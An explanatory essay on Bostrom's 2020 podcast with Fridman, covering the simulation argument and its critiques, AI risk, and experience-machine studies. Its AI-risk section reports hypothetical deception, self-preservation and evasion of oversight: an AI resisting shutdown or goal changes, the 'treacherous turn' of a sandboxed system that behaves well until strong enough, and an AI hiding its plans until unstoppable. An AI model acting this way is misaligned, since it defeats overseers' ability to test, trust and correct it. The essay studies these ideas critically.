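# Nick Bostrom and Lex Fridman on Superintelligence and the Simulation Argument (Lex Fridman Podcast #83, 2020)

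## The conversation, the speakers and what they took for granted

Episode 83 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, "Nick Bostrom: Simulation and Superintelligence", is a conversation of just under two hours between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Lex Fridman. Most of it concerns Bostrom's simulation argument, which aims to show that at least one of three propositions is true, one of which is that we live in a computer simulation. A shorter part near the end concerns superintelligence, an intellect with much greater general cognitive ability than any human. Bostrom had been publishing on the dangers of such machines since at least 2003, and the speakers rely on that work without explaining it.

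The Lex Fridman Podcast published the episode on 25 March 2020, although at least one podcast feed dates it 26 March. Bostrom and Fridman recorded it before the coronavirus pandemic broke out. Fridman later added a spoken introduction, sending his love to everyone bearing the burden of the crisis and leaving discussion of the pandemic for their next talk.

Bostrom, who was born in Sweden and had trained in physics, computational neuroscience and philosophy, was then a professor at Oxford and director of the Future of Humanity Institute, which he had founded there in 2005. Its philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists worked on large questions about the future of civilization. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. According to its website, which gives only the institute's side of a dispute with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, the faculty froze its fundraising and hiring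 starting in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Bostrom now works at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, which he also founded, and on his home page in 2026 he calls the birth of superintelligence "presumably not very far off".

Fridman had been a research scientist at MIT since 2015, working on robotics, machine learning and the ways people interact with AI. Much of the research he lists on his MIT page examines where drivers look, how hard they are concentrating and what they do when the car steers itself. One project, "Arguing Machines", is a framework for human supervision of opaque AI systems that make life-critical decisions, which he and his colleagues demonstrated on image classification and on steering data from Tesla cars. So he came to the conversation with practical experience of a small, present-day version of the problem that had occupied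 Bostrom for years. He also spoke as an engineer, telling Bostrom that getting to general intelligence looked to him like "a lot of work".

The outline that the Lex Fridman Podcast published with the episode gives the proportions:

| Part of the conversation | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation argument and related puzzles | 2:48 | 1:29:52 | about 87 minutes |
| Superintelligence | 1:29:52 | 1:47:27 | about 17½ minutes |
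| Utopia with artificial general intelligence | 1:47:27 | 1:52:41 | about 5 minutes |
| Meaning of life | 1:52:41 | 1:57:06 | about 4½ minutes |

Simulation and related topics therefore take up three quarters of the running time. Of that, a 17-minute segment, about as long as the whole discussion of superintelligence, covers the doomsday argument and similar puzzles. The doomsday argument is an attempt to infer how long humanity will last from one's own place in the order of human births.

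### Existential risk, superintelligence and alignment

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The second kind includes disasters that people survive, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Unlike ordinary dangers, such risks allow no second attempt. Fridman ends the episode by reading a passage in which Bostrom argues that the approach "cannot be one of trial and error", because nobody would be left in a position to learn from the mistake, and that people must foresee new threats and bear the cost of preventing them.

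In his introduction Fridman also recommends a short technical report from the institute. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, informally surveyed participants at a conference in Oxford in July 2008, asking for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median estimate for human extinction from all causes was 19 percent. Superintelligent AI and weapons based on molecular nanotechnology (manufacturing with atomic precision) ranked highest at 5 percent each, followed by war at 4, an engineered pandemic at 2 and nuclear war at 1. For a natural pandemic, which was probably on many listeners' minds in 2020, the median estimate was 0.05 percent for extinction but 60 percent for at least a million deaths.

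These numbers are old and were never a strong forecast. Sandberg and Bostrom asked readers to treat them with caution because they had left out non-responses, some of which may have meant zero, and expected several cognitive biases to have affected the rest. People attending a conference on global catastrophe are also not a random sample. Still, the answers for AI differ in an interesting way from those for war and natural pandemics. The median for war fell from 30 percent for at least a billion dead to 4 percent for extinction, and the median for a natural pandemic fell from 5 percent to 0.05 percent. For superintelligent AI, both medians were 5 percent. Medians of separate questions cannot prove what any one respondent thought, but these are consistent with a belief that an AI disaster that killed at least a billion people would probably kill everyone.

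*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) defines a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the most gifted people at almost everything, from original scientific work to dealing with others and judging wisely. The chess computer Deep Blue doesn't qualify because it is good at only one thing. Nor does the scientific community, which is too loosely integrated to count as an intellect; as Bostrom remarked, you cannot have a real-time conversation with it. In the episode he is less strict. He gives a working description of a superintelligence as a much faster learner that reasons better and makes more effective plans across a wide range of hard environments, and he later uses the scientific community as a loose example of something mind-like and far more capable than any individual. He also thinks a system could probably be fairly intelligent without being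 conscious, and his worry about superintelligence doesn't depend on the machine having feelings.

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct serve what people intend and value. The control problem is the wider question of how to ensure that a system more capable than its makers does not act against their interests. Bostrom uses the term "alignment" in the episode and Fridman uses "control problem", but neither explains why a problem would arise. A newcomer to the field might reasonably wonder, since people build these systems and would presumably build them to be helpful.

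### The control problem as Bostrom had argued it

Bostrom had given his answer in a 2012 paper and a 2014 book, starting from a claim about what kinds of mind are possible. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) asked readers to picture a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, on the other. According to his orthogonality thesis, more or less every point on that graph is a possible agent. There are some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not have the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a highly intelligent one with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. But under the thesis, a superintelligence whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi is as possible as one that cares about human welfare.

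Bostrom's argument depends on defining intelligence narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. Many people resist it because it seems that a clever enough mind would work out what is right and then do it. He answers with an imaginary character borrowed from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a pinprick on a Wednesday. That may be irrational, but he could still be superb at planning, which is what makes an agent powerful. So even if there are moral truths, and even if fully grasping them would move anyone to act on them, a machine could be very capable without having whatever faculty is needed to grasp them.

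I think the reply works, but it buys less than people sometimes suppose.

The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, and Bostrom says in a footnote that it does not cover how easy any of them would be to build. He did guess that a simple goal such as counting digits would be technically easier to install than humanlike values, but he was assuming that programmers would write the goal down. Which goals a system acquires from training on human writing and human feedback is an empirical question that the thesis does not settle.

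The instrumental convergence thesis explains why the strange goals would be dangerous. It holds that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal, so many different agents will have reason to pursue them. For example, an agent with a long-term goal is often more likely to achieve it if the agent keeps operating, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it places no value on its own survival. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has objected that superintelligent machines would have no desire for self-preservation, but Bostrom's argument assumes only that they have a goal and can plan. By similar reasoning, an agent has grounds to keep others from changing its final goals, to improve its own thinking and technology, and to acquire resources.

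A modest goal is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Bostrom considers an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can still raise the probability that it has succeeded by recounting them and building better instruments to check with. Each check adds less than the one before, but if the agent cares about nothing else and loses nothing by using resources, it never has a better use for them.

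The argument depends heavily on that "if", as Bostrom acknowledges. His most sweeping conclusion, that an agent would spread through the cosmos collecting matter, applies to a superintelligence with no serious rivals and the technology to expand with few resources. An agent with competitors faces strategic complications that he says nobody yet understands well. A software agent that can copy itself may also have little reason to preserve any particular copy.

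In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom objects to relying on tests to decide whether an AI system can be trusted. The passage is reprinted online as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. He imagines years in which driverless trucks and military drones have occasional accidents, but fewer with each smarter generation, so people conclude that smarter means safer. Researchers then build a general AI, keep it in a sandbox (a closed test environment), watch it behave better as its abilities grow, and let it out. In what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, the system that cooperated while it was weak begins to reshape the world according to its own goals once it is strong enough.

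His example of a harmless-sounding goal is "make the project's sponsor happy". At first the AI can only do this in roughly the way everyone had in mind, by answering questions helpfully, being charming and making money. As it becomes more capable, it serves the sponsor better, and no test reveals a problem. Eventually it is capable enough to achieve the goal more fully and reliably by putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. The sponsor would never have agreed to this, but the goal was the sponsor's happiness and didn't require agreement. The AI goes ahead if it is already too powerful to stop; otherwise, it has a reason to keep quiet about the idea until it is.

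In the example, the AI is helpful early on because helping is the best available means to its goal. The example doesn't require malice, or even deception from the start. But an AI with the goal the testers intended would have behaved the same way. If a system that shares its makers' aims and one that is biding its time would both almost certainly pass a test, then the testers learn little from a pass about which one they have.

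The argument is weaker for systems of middling ability. Such a system might try to deceive its testers and get caught, which would warn them. Bostrom skips this stage, moving from a system that behaves well to one that strikes "without warning or provocation". He shows that this path is possible and that good test results cannot rule it out. How likely it is depends on how early a system learns to hide its aims and on whether its makers can examine it in ways other than watching its behavior.

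### The question Bostrom did not answer

Fridman came close to drawing all this out when, soon after the conversation turned to superintelligence, he asked whether such a system would need some kind of body to be a threat or could be purely digital. Bostrom replied that a purely digital system would be enough. He said its power to affect the world could be very strong even with few ways of acting on it, and he thought the ability to type text on a screen would be "ample".

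Fridman then asked how a system confined to the digital world could pose an existential risk, and what its "attack vectors" would be. Bostrom took a step back and stressed the "huge positive potential" of machine intelligence. He said some of his writing had concentrated on what could go wrong because, when he wrote *Superintelligence*, he felt that people were neglecting the question of what would happen if AI succeeded. Since 2014, he said, far more people had recognized the pitfalls and research groups were working on alignment, so it was now important to discuss the upside again. Fridman agreed that public discussion had tilted towards the negative and asked about the benefits, and neither man returned to the attack vectors.

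It is a pity, because Bostrom's earlier work contains parts of an answer. In the sandbox story, the researchers release the AI because its conduct has persuaded them that it is safe. The sponsor's AI gives good advice and earns money long before it does any harm, and people who profit from a system's advice tend to act on more of it. A machine that can only produce text can therefore still act through the people who read that text. In the 2003 paper, Bostrom adds that software is easy to copy, so one such system could quickly become a great many, and that a superintelligence could speed up the development of new technologies, including advanced weapons.

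This is a reconstruction, and it doesn't answer the hardest part of Fridman's question. Getting from persuasive text to a catastrophe takes a series of steps in the physical world, and people might refuse, check or bungle each one. How much protection those people offer depends on how much they have already handed over to the machine. Bostrom asserts "ample" on that point but gives no argument for it in the episode.

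## Bostrom's simulation argument and whether it shows that we are simulated

Bostrom defined the simulation hypothesis as the claim that we live in a computer simulation. He meant literally that some advanced civilization built many computers, and that our world, our brains and our feelings exist because one of those computers is running certain programs. The hypothesis is one of three propositions in the simulation argument, which leaves open which of them is true. Fridman remarked that the terms would confuse people.

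*The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to look for signs of alien technology, wrongly credits Bostrom with the conclusion that simulated minds would vastly outnumber biological ones, so that any conscious being is far more likely to be simulated. Bostrom points out in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025) that a person can accept the argument and reject the hypothesis that we are simulated.

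### Three propositions and a formula

The propositions, roughly as Bostrom gave them to Fridman, are:

1. Almost all civilizations at our stage of development go extinct before they reach technological maturity.
2. Almost all civilizations that reach technological maturity lose interest in running ancestor simulations.
3. We are almost certainly living in a computer simulation.

Technological maturity is the stage at which a civilization has nearly all the widely useful technologies that physics allows. An ancestor simulation contains people like us, simulated in enough detail to be conscious, so the argument assumes that the right computation can be conscious whatever material runs it. Bostrom said the argument doesn't require full maturity. A civilization only has to become able to run many simulations, and the argument works the same way whether that takes a hundred years or fifty million.

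To show that a mature civilization could do this cheaply, Bostrom (2003), in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*, made some rough estimates. He put the human brain at $10^{14}$ to $10^{17}$ operations per second. For 100 billion people living 50 years each, he got $10^{33}$ to $10^{36}$ operations for the entire mental history of humankind. A computer with the mass of a large planet, using only designs that engineers already understand, might perform $10^{42}$ operations per second. On these figures it could run through all of human mental history in a millionth of a second. (His factors actually multiply out to about ten times as many operations as he wrote down, which hardly matters with so much room to spare.)

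The formula at the centre of the paper has three inputs. $f_P$ is the fraction of human-level civilizations that survive to a "posthuman" stage, the paper's term for something close to technological maturity. $f_I$ is the fraction of those that are interested in running ancestor simulations, and $N_I$ is the average number that each interested civilization runs. Multiplying the three gives the number of simulated histories for every original one. The fraction of people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is then

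$$f_{\text{sim}} = \frac{f_P f_I N_I}{f_P f_I N_I + 1}$$

where the 1 stands for the original history. The number of people in each history cancels out, because Bostrom assumed that it was the same on average for both kinds.

Suppose that only one civilization in a hundred survives, only one in a hundred of the survivors is interested, and each of those runs a million simulations. Then there are 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100 simulated histories for each original, and $f_{\text{sim}}$ is 100/101, or about 99 percent. So even if survival and interest are both rare, almost everyone is in a simulation. One of the fractions has to be tiny to change this result. If survival stays at one in a hundred but only one survivor in a hundred million is interested, the product falls to 0.0001 and $f_{\text{sim}}$ to about 0.01 percent.

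Bostrom thinks $N_I$ would be enormous. He told Fridman to imagine a civilization that lasts millions of years and could make simulations with a tiny part of its resources, without much debate over whether to spend half its GDP on one. If he is right, $f_{\text{sim}}$ is close to 1 unless $f_P$ or $f_I$ is close to zero.

### From "most people" to "probably me"

The formula describes a population, so drawing a conclusion about oneself takes a further step. Joe Rogan had trouble with that step when Bostrom appeared on his podcast in September 2019. He objected that we might be living before anyone has made a simulation, an objection that became known as his "fourth option". Fridman raised it again, asking why we must be in a simulation now if somebody eventually creates one.

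Bostrom's answer is the bland indifference principle. If x percent of people with experiences like yours are simulated, and you cannot tell whether you are one of them, you should be x percent confident that you are. In the 2003 paper, Bostrom compares this to a stretch of junk DNA that x percent of people carry with no noticeable effect. Until you take a test, you should be x percent confident that you carry it. This holds even though carriers and non-carriers have very different lives, because none of the differences indicates who carries it.

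The principle counts against Rogan's objection because everyone with experiences like ours, simulated or not, could guess that they live before the first simulation. If most of these people are simulated and they all make that guess, most of them are wrong. Bostrom also argued to Fridman that if everybody with your experiences were simulated, you could be certain that you were. Your confidence should therefore rise towards certainty as the simulated proportion rises through 90, 99 and 99.9 percent. It would be odd for it to stay at one half until the last unsimulated person disappeared.

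The principle applies only to someone with no relevant information, and Bostrom thinks a few people may have some. Simulators might prefer to simulate remarkable lives, so Elon Musk has a little more reason than a Peruvian farmer to wonder whether he is simulated. This probably shouldn't worry anyone else much. By Bostrom's count, one-person simulations would have to outnumber ancestor simulations by about 100 billion to one before they contained most simulated people.

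### A stronger assumption and the doomsday argument

Fridman asked whether this was connected to the doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter devised and the philosopher John Leslie developed. Bostrom explained it with two urns, one holding balls numbered 1 to 10 and the other holding balls numbered 1 to a million. If you draw a ball at random from one of the urns, without knowing which, and it is number 7, you should be almost sure that it came from the urn with ten balls.

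The doomsday argument treats a person's birth rank, their place in the order of all human births, as a draw from such an urn. In Bostrom's example, there will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion humans in total, and you start by giving the smaller number a 5 percent chance. Your birth rank is about 100 billion. Any given rank up to 200 billion is a thousand times more likely if the total is 200 billion than if it is 200 trillion. The starting odds of 5 to 95 therefore become 5,000 to 95, and the probability that humanity ends at the smaller number rises from 5 percent to about 98 percent.

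The doomsday argument draws a large conclusion from your place in the order of human births. Bostrom said most people think something must be wrong with the argument, but it has been hard to say what, and he finds it inconclusive himself. It depends on the self-sampling assumption, the rule that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all observers in some class. Here the class is every human who will ever live. But you already know roughly where you are in the sequence, and you weren't actually selected at random.

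Bostrom takes seriously the assumption that we are fairly typical observers. If the universe is big enough, then for each possible wrong value of a physical constant, some observer will measure that value through a fluke or a hallucination. So we seem to need the assumption in order to treat our own measurements as evidence.

The simulation argument needs a weaker assumption than the doomsday argument. You only have to divide your belief among the people who, for all you know, you might be. You know that you aren't the first human or one born in the distant future, but according to Bostrom you don't know whether you are simulated. So a person can reject the doomsday argument and still accept the bland indifference principle.

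### What would a mature civilization want?

Fridman then described what he called a "cognitive trick". It feels unlikely to him that every civilization destroys itself, or that they all lose interest in simulations, so his mind naturally goes to the conclusion that we live in one. When he asked whether that was the wrong place for it to go, Bostrom said, "Not necessarily."

Fridman's reasoning is valid. Someone who gives 10 percent to near-universal extinction and 10 percent to near-universal loss of interest has at least 80 percent left for the simulation hypothesis. But the result depends on those two estimates, and Bostrom doubts that anyone can estimate the probability of loss of interest. He expects almost every civilization to build machine superintelligence before it can run many ancestor simulations, and that could change the civilization's goals. Its members might also gain direct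 control over their own minds. At present, a person who wants the pleasure of a fine meal has to earn money and go to a restaurant. A being that could switch the pleasure on directly wouldn't need to do much of that, and in the 2003 paper Bostrom suggests that it might not need to run simulations for fun either.

Fridman's intuition has some merit, because the loss of interest has to be almost total. In the worked example, one interested civilization in a hundred was plenty, and $f_I$ includes any civilization where a few rich enthusiasts are free to run simulations. Even a universal moral objection to simulating people who suffer would not be enough unless every civilization also enforced it.

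Bostrom replied that advanced minds might all discover the same overwhelming reason for or against some course of action, a reason we are too limited to see. Later in the episode he compared our position to knowing the first seven digits of a ten-digit number when all that matters is whether the number is odd or even. His argument is a good reason to be unsure about what mature civilizations would want, but it is not evidence that they would all give up simulations.

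Bostrom would not give Fridman any odds, saying he had "historically tended to punt" on the question. In the 2003 paper he recommends dividing belief roughly evenly among the three propositions, but in the episode he said equal shares weren't necessarily the best supported. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, cites Bostrom's 2005 work for a probability of about 20 percent that we are in a simulation. In the FAQ Bostrom assigns the hypothesis a "substantial probability" and says a specific number could give a false impression of precision. He adds that people who accept the argument often find it obvious which proposition is true, but they disagree about which one.

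Although Bostrom has worked on the dangers of AI, he told Fridman that a hostile AI is the wrong kind of catastrophe to support the extinction alternative. A machine that killed everyone could reach technological maturity itself, and it might then run ancestor simulations. The abstract of the 2003 paper obscures this point by referring to the extinction of the human species, which would certainly happen in this case. The formula and Bostrom's short restatement in *The Simulation Argument* (2009) refer to civilizations instead, and a machine that took over would presumably count as continuing the existing civilization.

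So a hostile AI mostly shifts the uncertainty from whether a civilization survives to whether the AI would want to simulate people like us. Bostrom said only that it might be more or less inclined to do so than we would be. The extinction proposition requires almost every civilization to end without leaving such a successor. A meteorite could destroy us, but it is hard to see how meteorites could destroy nearly every civilization in the cosmos.

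### The 2011 correction

The formula contained a mistake that went unreported for eight years. In *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) traced it to the assumption that lets the number of people cancel out of the formula. An ancestor simulation covers only the period before a civilization becomes able to run simulations. If civilizations that never run simulations have vastly larger populations during that early period, most people could live outside simulations even if most civilizations run them.

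In a hypothetical case, one civilization has 100 trillion people and never runs a simulation. Another has 100 billion people, reaches maturity and simulates its own history 100 times, producing 10 trillion simulated people. With $f_P$ at one half, the formula gives a simulated share of 50/51, or 98 percent. Counting people directly gives 10 trillion simulated people out of about 110 trillion, or 9 percent.

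One of Bostrom and Kulczycki's two repairs assumes that the average early populations of simulating and non-simulating civilizations don't differ by an astronomical factor. They show that a limit of a million is enough. If simulating civilizations have about 100 billion people in their early period, the others would need an average of more than 100 million billion for the argument to fail. Even with 20 billion people alive at a time, a civilization would need some 100 million years to reach that number, without going extinct or developing advanced technology.

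The alternative repair uses what we know about our own place in history. Bostrom and Kulczycki rank people by how close their births were to the creation of the first one-megahertz processor. Each history contains at most one person with rank one billion. If most histories with such a person are simulated, someone who knows they have this rank should expect to be simulated, no matter how many people live at other times.

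Wehr (2017) tried to write both repairs in formal logic and found errors in each. Wehr fixed the errors but thought the corrected arguments were much less impressive than the originals had seemed, partly because the English versions relied on vague words for very large and very small quantities. The early-population assumption still looks fairly safe, because only a strange universe would violate it.

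### How much would a simulator have to compute?

A newer attack is on the claim that simulations would be cheap. Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, starts from the physical fact that erasing a bit of information costs a minimum amount of energy. He estimates what it would take to set up three simulations:

| What is simulated | Smallest detail (cm) | Information (bits) | Minimum energy (erg) |
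|---|---|---|---|
| Visible universe | $1.6 \times 10^{-33}$ | $3.5 \times 10^{124}$ | $8.9 \times 10^{108}$ |
| Earth, full detail | $1.6 \times 10^{-33}$ | $9.8 \times 10^{74}$ | $3.0 \times 10^{59}$ |
| Earth, low detail | $1.2 \times 10^{-21}$ | $1.65 \times 10^{51}$ | $4.3 \times 10^{35}$ |

The visible universe contains only about $2.7 \times 10^{78}$ erg, so simulating all of it is out of the question. A fully detailed Earth would use up the mass of a globular cluster, a dense ball of stars, and would need about as much energy again for each time step. Vazza also considers a low-detail Earth and bases its resolution on high-energy neutrinos, particles that pass right through the planet and that physicists detect on the other side. In the journal version of *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, Vazza acknowledges that setting up this simulation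 would take only the energy the Sun gives off in two minutes, which a fairly advanced civilization might manage. But Vazza calculates that even a black hole used as a computer would run it far too slowly.

Bostrom conceded in 2003 that simulating the whole universe down to the quantum level was infeasible without radically new physics, but he argued that nobody would need to. The simulators could leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, store distant stars in compressed form, and fill in tiny details when somebody was about to look. If anyone did notice an inconsistency, the simulators could edit that person's memory or rerun the last few seconds. They could also generate a detector's records of a neutrino passing through the Earth without simulating its passage.

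Storing a single moment of Vazza's low-detail Earth would take about a hundred trillion times as many bits as the number of operations Bostrom estimates for all human thought in history. Edge and Brown (2026) argued for Bostrom's picture in a commentary in the same journal. In their essay about it, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, they say the thing to simulate is experience, and they complain that Vazza spends only one paragraph on this possibility. In that paragraph, he suggests that once several people share a world and do experiments in it, the resources required would "quickly escalate" to something like those needed for his simulated planet. They reply that he asserts this without showing it.

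They have a point, but Bostrom has not worked out how much computing power his alternative would need either. His total essentially covers only running brains. It leaves out the computation needed to monitor billions of minds, anticipate their measurements and keep all their records consistent, and he allowed in a footnote that simulating our computers might one day take more computing power than simulating us. But his margin is enormous: if the true requirement were a billion times his estimate, a planet-sized computer would still get through human history in a few hours. Vazza (2026) responded to the commentary by joking on social media that the two sides could tell each other "you miss the point" forever, and said that he stood by his view.

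In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025), Faizal and colleagues argue that a complete theory of physics must include truths that no algorithm can reach, so no computer could simulate our universe. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) replies that this confuses what people can prove about a process with what a computer can run. A program can run even if some facts about it have no proof. And Bostrom's simulators would reproduce only what people observe, which is much less than all of physics.

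### Can evidence from inside a simulation support the argument?

Vazza accepts that a universe with very different physical constants could simulate ours. The simulation hypothesis could therefore still be true, but this possibility poses a problem for the simulation argument. Bostrom estimates computing power from the physics we observe, and if we are in a simulation, the physics outside it could be quite different.

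Birch (2012) turns this into an objection in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*. Bostrom needs good evidence about the physical limits of computers to show that simulations would be numerous, but he can apply the bland indifference principle only if we have no good evidence that we are flesh and blood. Birch finds it strange that we could have better evidence about planet-sized computers than about our own hands.

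Bostrom replies in the FAQ that if we are not in a simulation, our evidence about computers is sound and the argument holds, and if we are in one, the third proposition is true anyway. Birch had already answered a version of this reply. He argued that even if we were simulated, it would not follow that most people like us are, because computing might be scarce in the world outside and ours might be one of very few simulations. We also could not infer a minimum for the computing power outside from the machines we see, since simulators could fake the appearance of a powerful computer without building one.

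He adapts the DNA example to show what goes wrong. Suppose you hear that 60 percent of people carry the sequence, but only non-carriers can rely on the figure they are given. If you are a carrier, the real proportion could be anything. It is no longer clear that you should be 60 percent confident that you carry it, or how confident you should be. So Bostrom can still say that we are simulated or one of his other propositions is true, but he can no longer infer from this how likely it is that we are simulated.

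Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, offers a way around this problem. He first supposes that we are not simulated. Our evidence about physics is then good, and we can estimate how many simulated people there are for each unsimulated one. In his example, there is a 90 percent chance that there are none and a 10 percent chance that there are 100, so the expected number is 10.

Being unsimulated in a world with no simulations is nine times as likely as being unsimulated in a world with them, so these possibilities get weights of 9 and 1. The world with simulations has 100 simulated people for each unsimulated one, so being simulated there gets a weight of 100. The odds that you are simulated are therefore at least 100 to 10, or ten to one, even though you began by supposing that simulations would probably never exist.

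Unlike Bostrom's argument, this one is for the simulation hypothesis itself. It is also very sensitive to guesses about unlikely futures. By the same arithmetic, a one-in-a-million chance of a billion simulated people for each real one gives odds of a thousand to one that we are simulated. Thomas admits that people could reject his starting estimates, and he discusses a subtler problem with deciding who counts as being in our situation. If part of our evidence is that the universe really is vast and mostly lifeless, then few simulated people share that evidence, because simulators would probably fake the empty parts. He tentatively thinks one can answer this, for instance by holding that our evidence is only that the universe looks that way.

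Thomas also disagrees with Bostrom about what would count as evidence. Bostrom told Fridman that as we get closer to technological maturity, extinction before we reach it becomes less likely and the other two propositions become more likely. He had made a stronger claim in 2003, writing that running ancestor simulations ourselves would be strong evidence against both extinction and loss of interest, and that we would then have to conclude that we were simulated.

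In Thomas's counterexample, one original world runs 100 simulated worlds, and each of those runs 100 more, which run no simulations themselves. Of the 10,101 worlds, only 101 contain simulations. If all the worlds have the same population, someone who knows nothing about their own world should put the odds of being simulated at 10,100 to 1. Someone who sees simulations running in their world should put them at 100 to 1. They are still very probably simulated, but seeing the simulations has made it less likely.

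Bostrom's FAQ partly supports this. He expects simulators to stop simulated civilizations from using too much computing power, so that most civilizations never run genuine simulations of their own. If so, a civilization that managed to run them would have some reason to think it was not simulated. But it would also have learned that simulations are possible and that somebody wants to make them, which is a reason to think it is simulated. Which reason is stronger depends on how often simulators allow simulations within simulations, and nobody has evidence about that.

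## Fridman's hopes for machine companions and Bostrom's question about consciousness

When Bostrom explained on the Lex Fridman Podcast how little of a world simulators would need to compute, Fridman said this interested him as an engineer. He wanted to know how to build a virtual world that people wouldn't want to leave. Bostrom thought that might be too low a bar, since some people surely wanted to keep playing Pong. Fridman replied that Pong players eventually left. He meant a world where somebody would choose to spend a whole life, and he said the game would then become that person's reality by choice, without having fooled anyone.

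Fridman had recently got a lot of Roomba robot vacuums and made them scream or moan as if in pain to see how he would react. They seemed conscious to him "pretty quickly", even though he had programmed the screams himself. He said he was harder to fool about intelligence. He concluded that the illusion of consciousness is enough for a social interaction "that's as good as if the thing was conscious", and admitted that he was making it about himself.

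There is a good argument for this that Fridman didn't spell out. Nobody observes a friend's consciousness directly. A friend can comfort you only through words, expressions and behavior, so a machine that supplied all of these could comfort you just as well.

In Huberman Lab's *Dr. Lex Fridman* (2021), Fridman later told the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman what kind of company he had in mind. He hoped for a robot in every home that would be a family member, like a dog that could also speak your language. He said roboticists generally disapprove of anthropomorphism, the habit of projecting lifelike features onto objects, but he called it a "superpower". His ideal companion would have its own goals and could say no to its owner, or even leave.

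Above all, Fridman wanted a machine companion to remember the moments it shared with its user. His example was a refrigerator, which is there every time you eat ice cream late at night with a broken heart but remembers none of it. He said machine learning in 2021 had no technique for building up shared moments like these. He didn't think the companion needed a body, because a voice and the ability to listen would be enough to address loneliness. He also wanted it to serve the user's long-term happiness instead of maximizing engagement, and he thought users should own their data and be able to delete it all and leave. He hoped that people who explored their loneliness this way would treat each other better.

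This is a much larger ambition than anything he put to Bostrom, and it depends on more than the machine seeming conscious.

### The experience machine

Bostrom had already brought up a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which future neuroscientists build a machine that can give you any experience you want. You could seem to be a great artist or a great lover for the rest of your life, while your body floats in a tank. Nozick thought that most people might go there for a holiday but would refuse to move in permanently. If so, they must value something besides how their lives feel.

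One candidate is real connection with other people. Bostrom said that if you gave somebody flowers in a machine built only for you, you would see a smile but nobody would be happier. Another candidate is having an effect on history.

Bostrom then made two additions to Nozick's story. First, he said people's reluctance to enter the machine might come from attachment to the life they already have. Suppose Fridman were told that his life of podcasts and research was the dream, and that he was really a peanut farmer in Peru. Bostrom expected that many people in this position would rather keep the familiar life. Fridman said he would be quite willing to take the leap to Peru, and Bostrom checked that he had understood the farm was the real life. Second, Bostrom said the machine becomes more attractive if you can interact with other people inside it, and more attractive still if what you do there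 has lasting effects on the world.

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested the first idea in 2010. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been living in an experience machine, then asked whether they wanted to unplug. Each version of the question went to 24 students, according to Weijers (2018) in *Experience Machine Experiments*. When real life meant a maximum-security prison, 87 percent preferred to stay in the machine, according to Rowland (2017) in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*. When it meant being a millionaire in Monaco, 50 percent did. In a version saying only that life outside was not at all like the life they knew, 59 percent did, according to a note in Weijers (2013), *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*

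We can't learn much from the prison result, since most people would do a lot to avoid prison. The Monaco result is more informative, because someone who cared only about pleasure or only about reality would have had good reason to go there. But half of 24 students is 12 people, and a sample that small is compatible with a true figure from about 31 to 69 percent. Rowland also relays the objection that a preference for the familiar can still affect answers to De Brigard's version, because the machine is now the familiar option.

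In Weijers's 2013 test of Nozick's original question, 84 percent chose reality. He then asked about a stranger, Boris, so that neither option would be familiar. Boris had already spent half his life in a machine and had enjoyed that half much more. About 55 percent said that he should choose the machine. Rowland changed the story so that both lives would be equally happy, and 73 of 81 people chose reality for Boris. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* criticizes Rowland for not letting participants answer that the two lives were equally good. But he also asked them to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference.

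Together these results suggest that people care about reality, but that many would give it up for a happier life. Rowland's 90 percent doesn't measure how much they care, because Boris gave up nothing by choosing reality. De Brigard (2025) still attributes the reluctance to psychological factors such as status quo bias and risk aversion, but his students' answers don't fully support his title, *Reality Doesn't Matter*.

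Bostrom's explanation was a little different. He suggested that people want to continue the projects and relationships they already have, which needn't be a bias. Weijers's 2018 survey supports him on relationships. Of 140 people offered a machine for one person, 42 percent said that accepting would be best for them. Among another 101 people, who were told that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, 68 percent said accepting would be best. They would never see the real people again either way, so staying out had lost much of its appeal.

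A person with a machine companion gives up far less than the person in the tank, because they keep their friends and their place in the world and usually know that the companion is a machine. Only the problem of the flowers remains from Nozick's objection.

### Is there a second mind?

Fridman tried to answer that problem too, by imagining that you have a wife inside the machine who has hopes and fears and goes on with her life after you unplug. Bostrom said it depends on how the machine produces her. If she is only an image, like a photograph on the wall, you can tear it up without harming anyone. But he said that if the machine simulates her brain neuron by neuron, and she can do everything you can, she is very plausibly conscious, and how you treat her has consequences for her.

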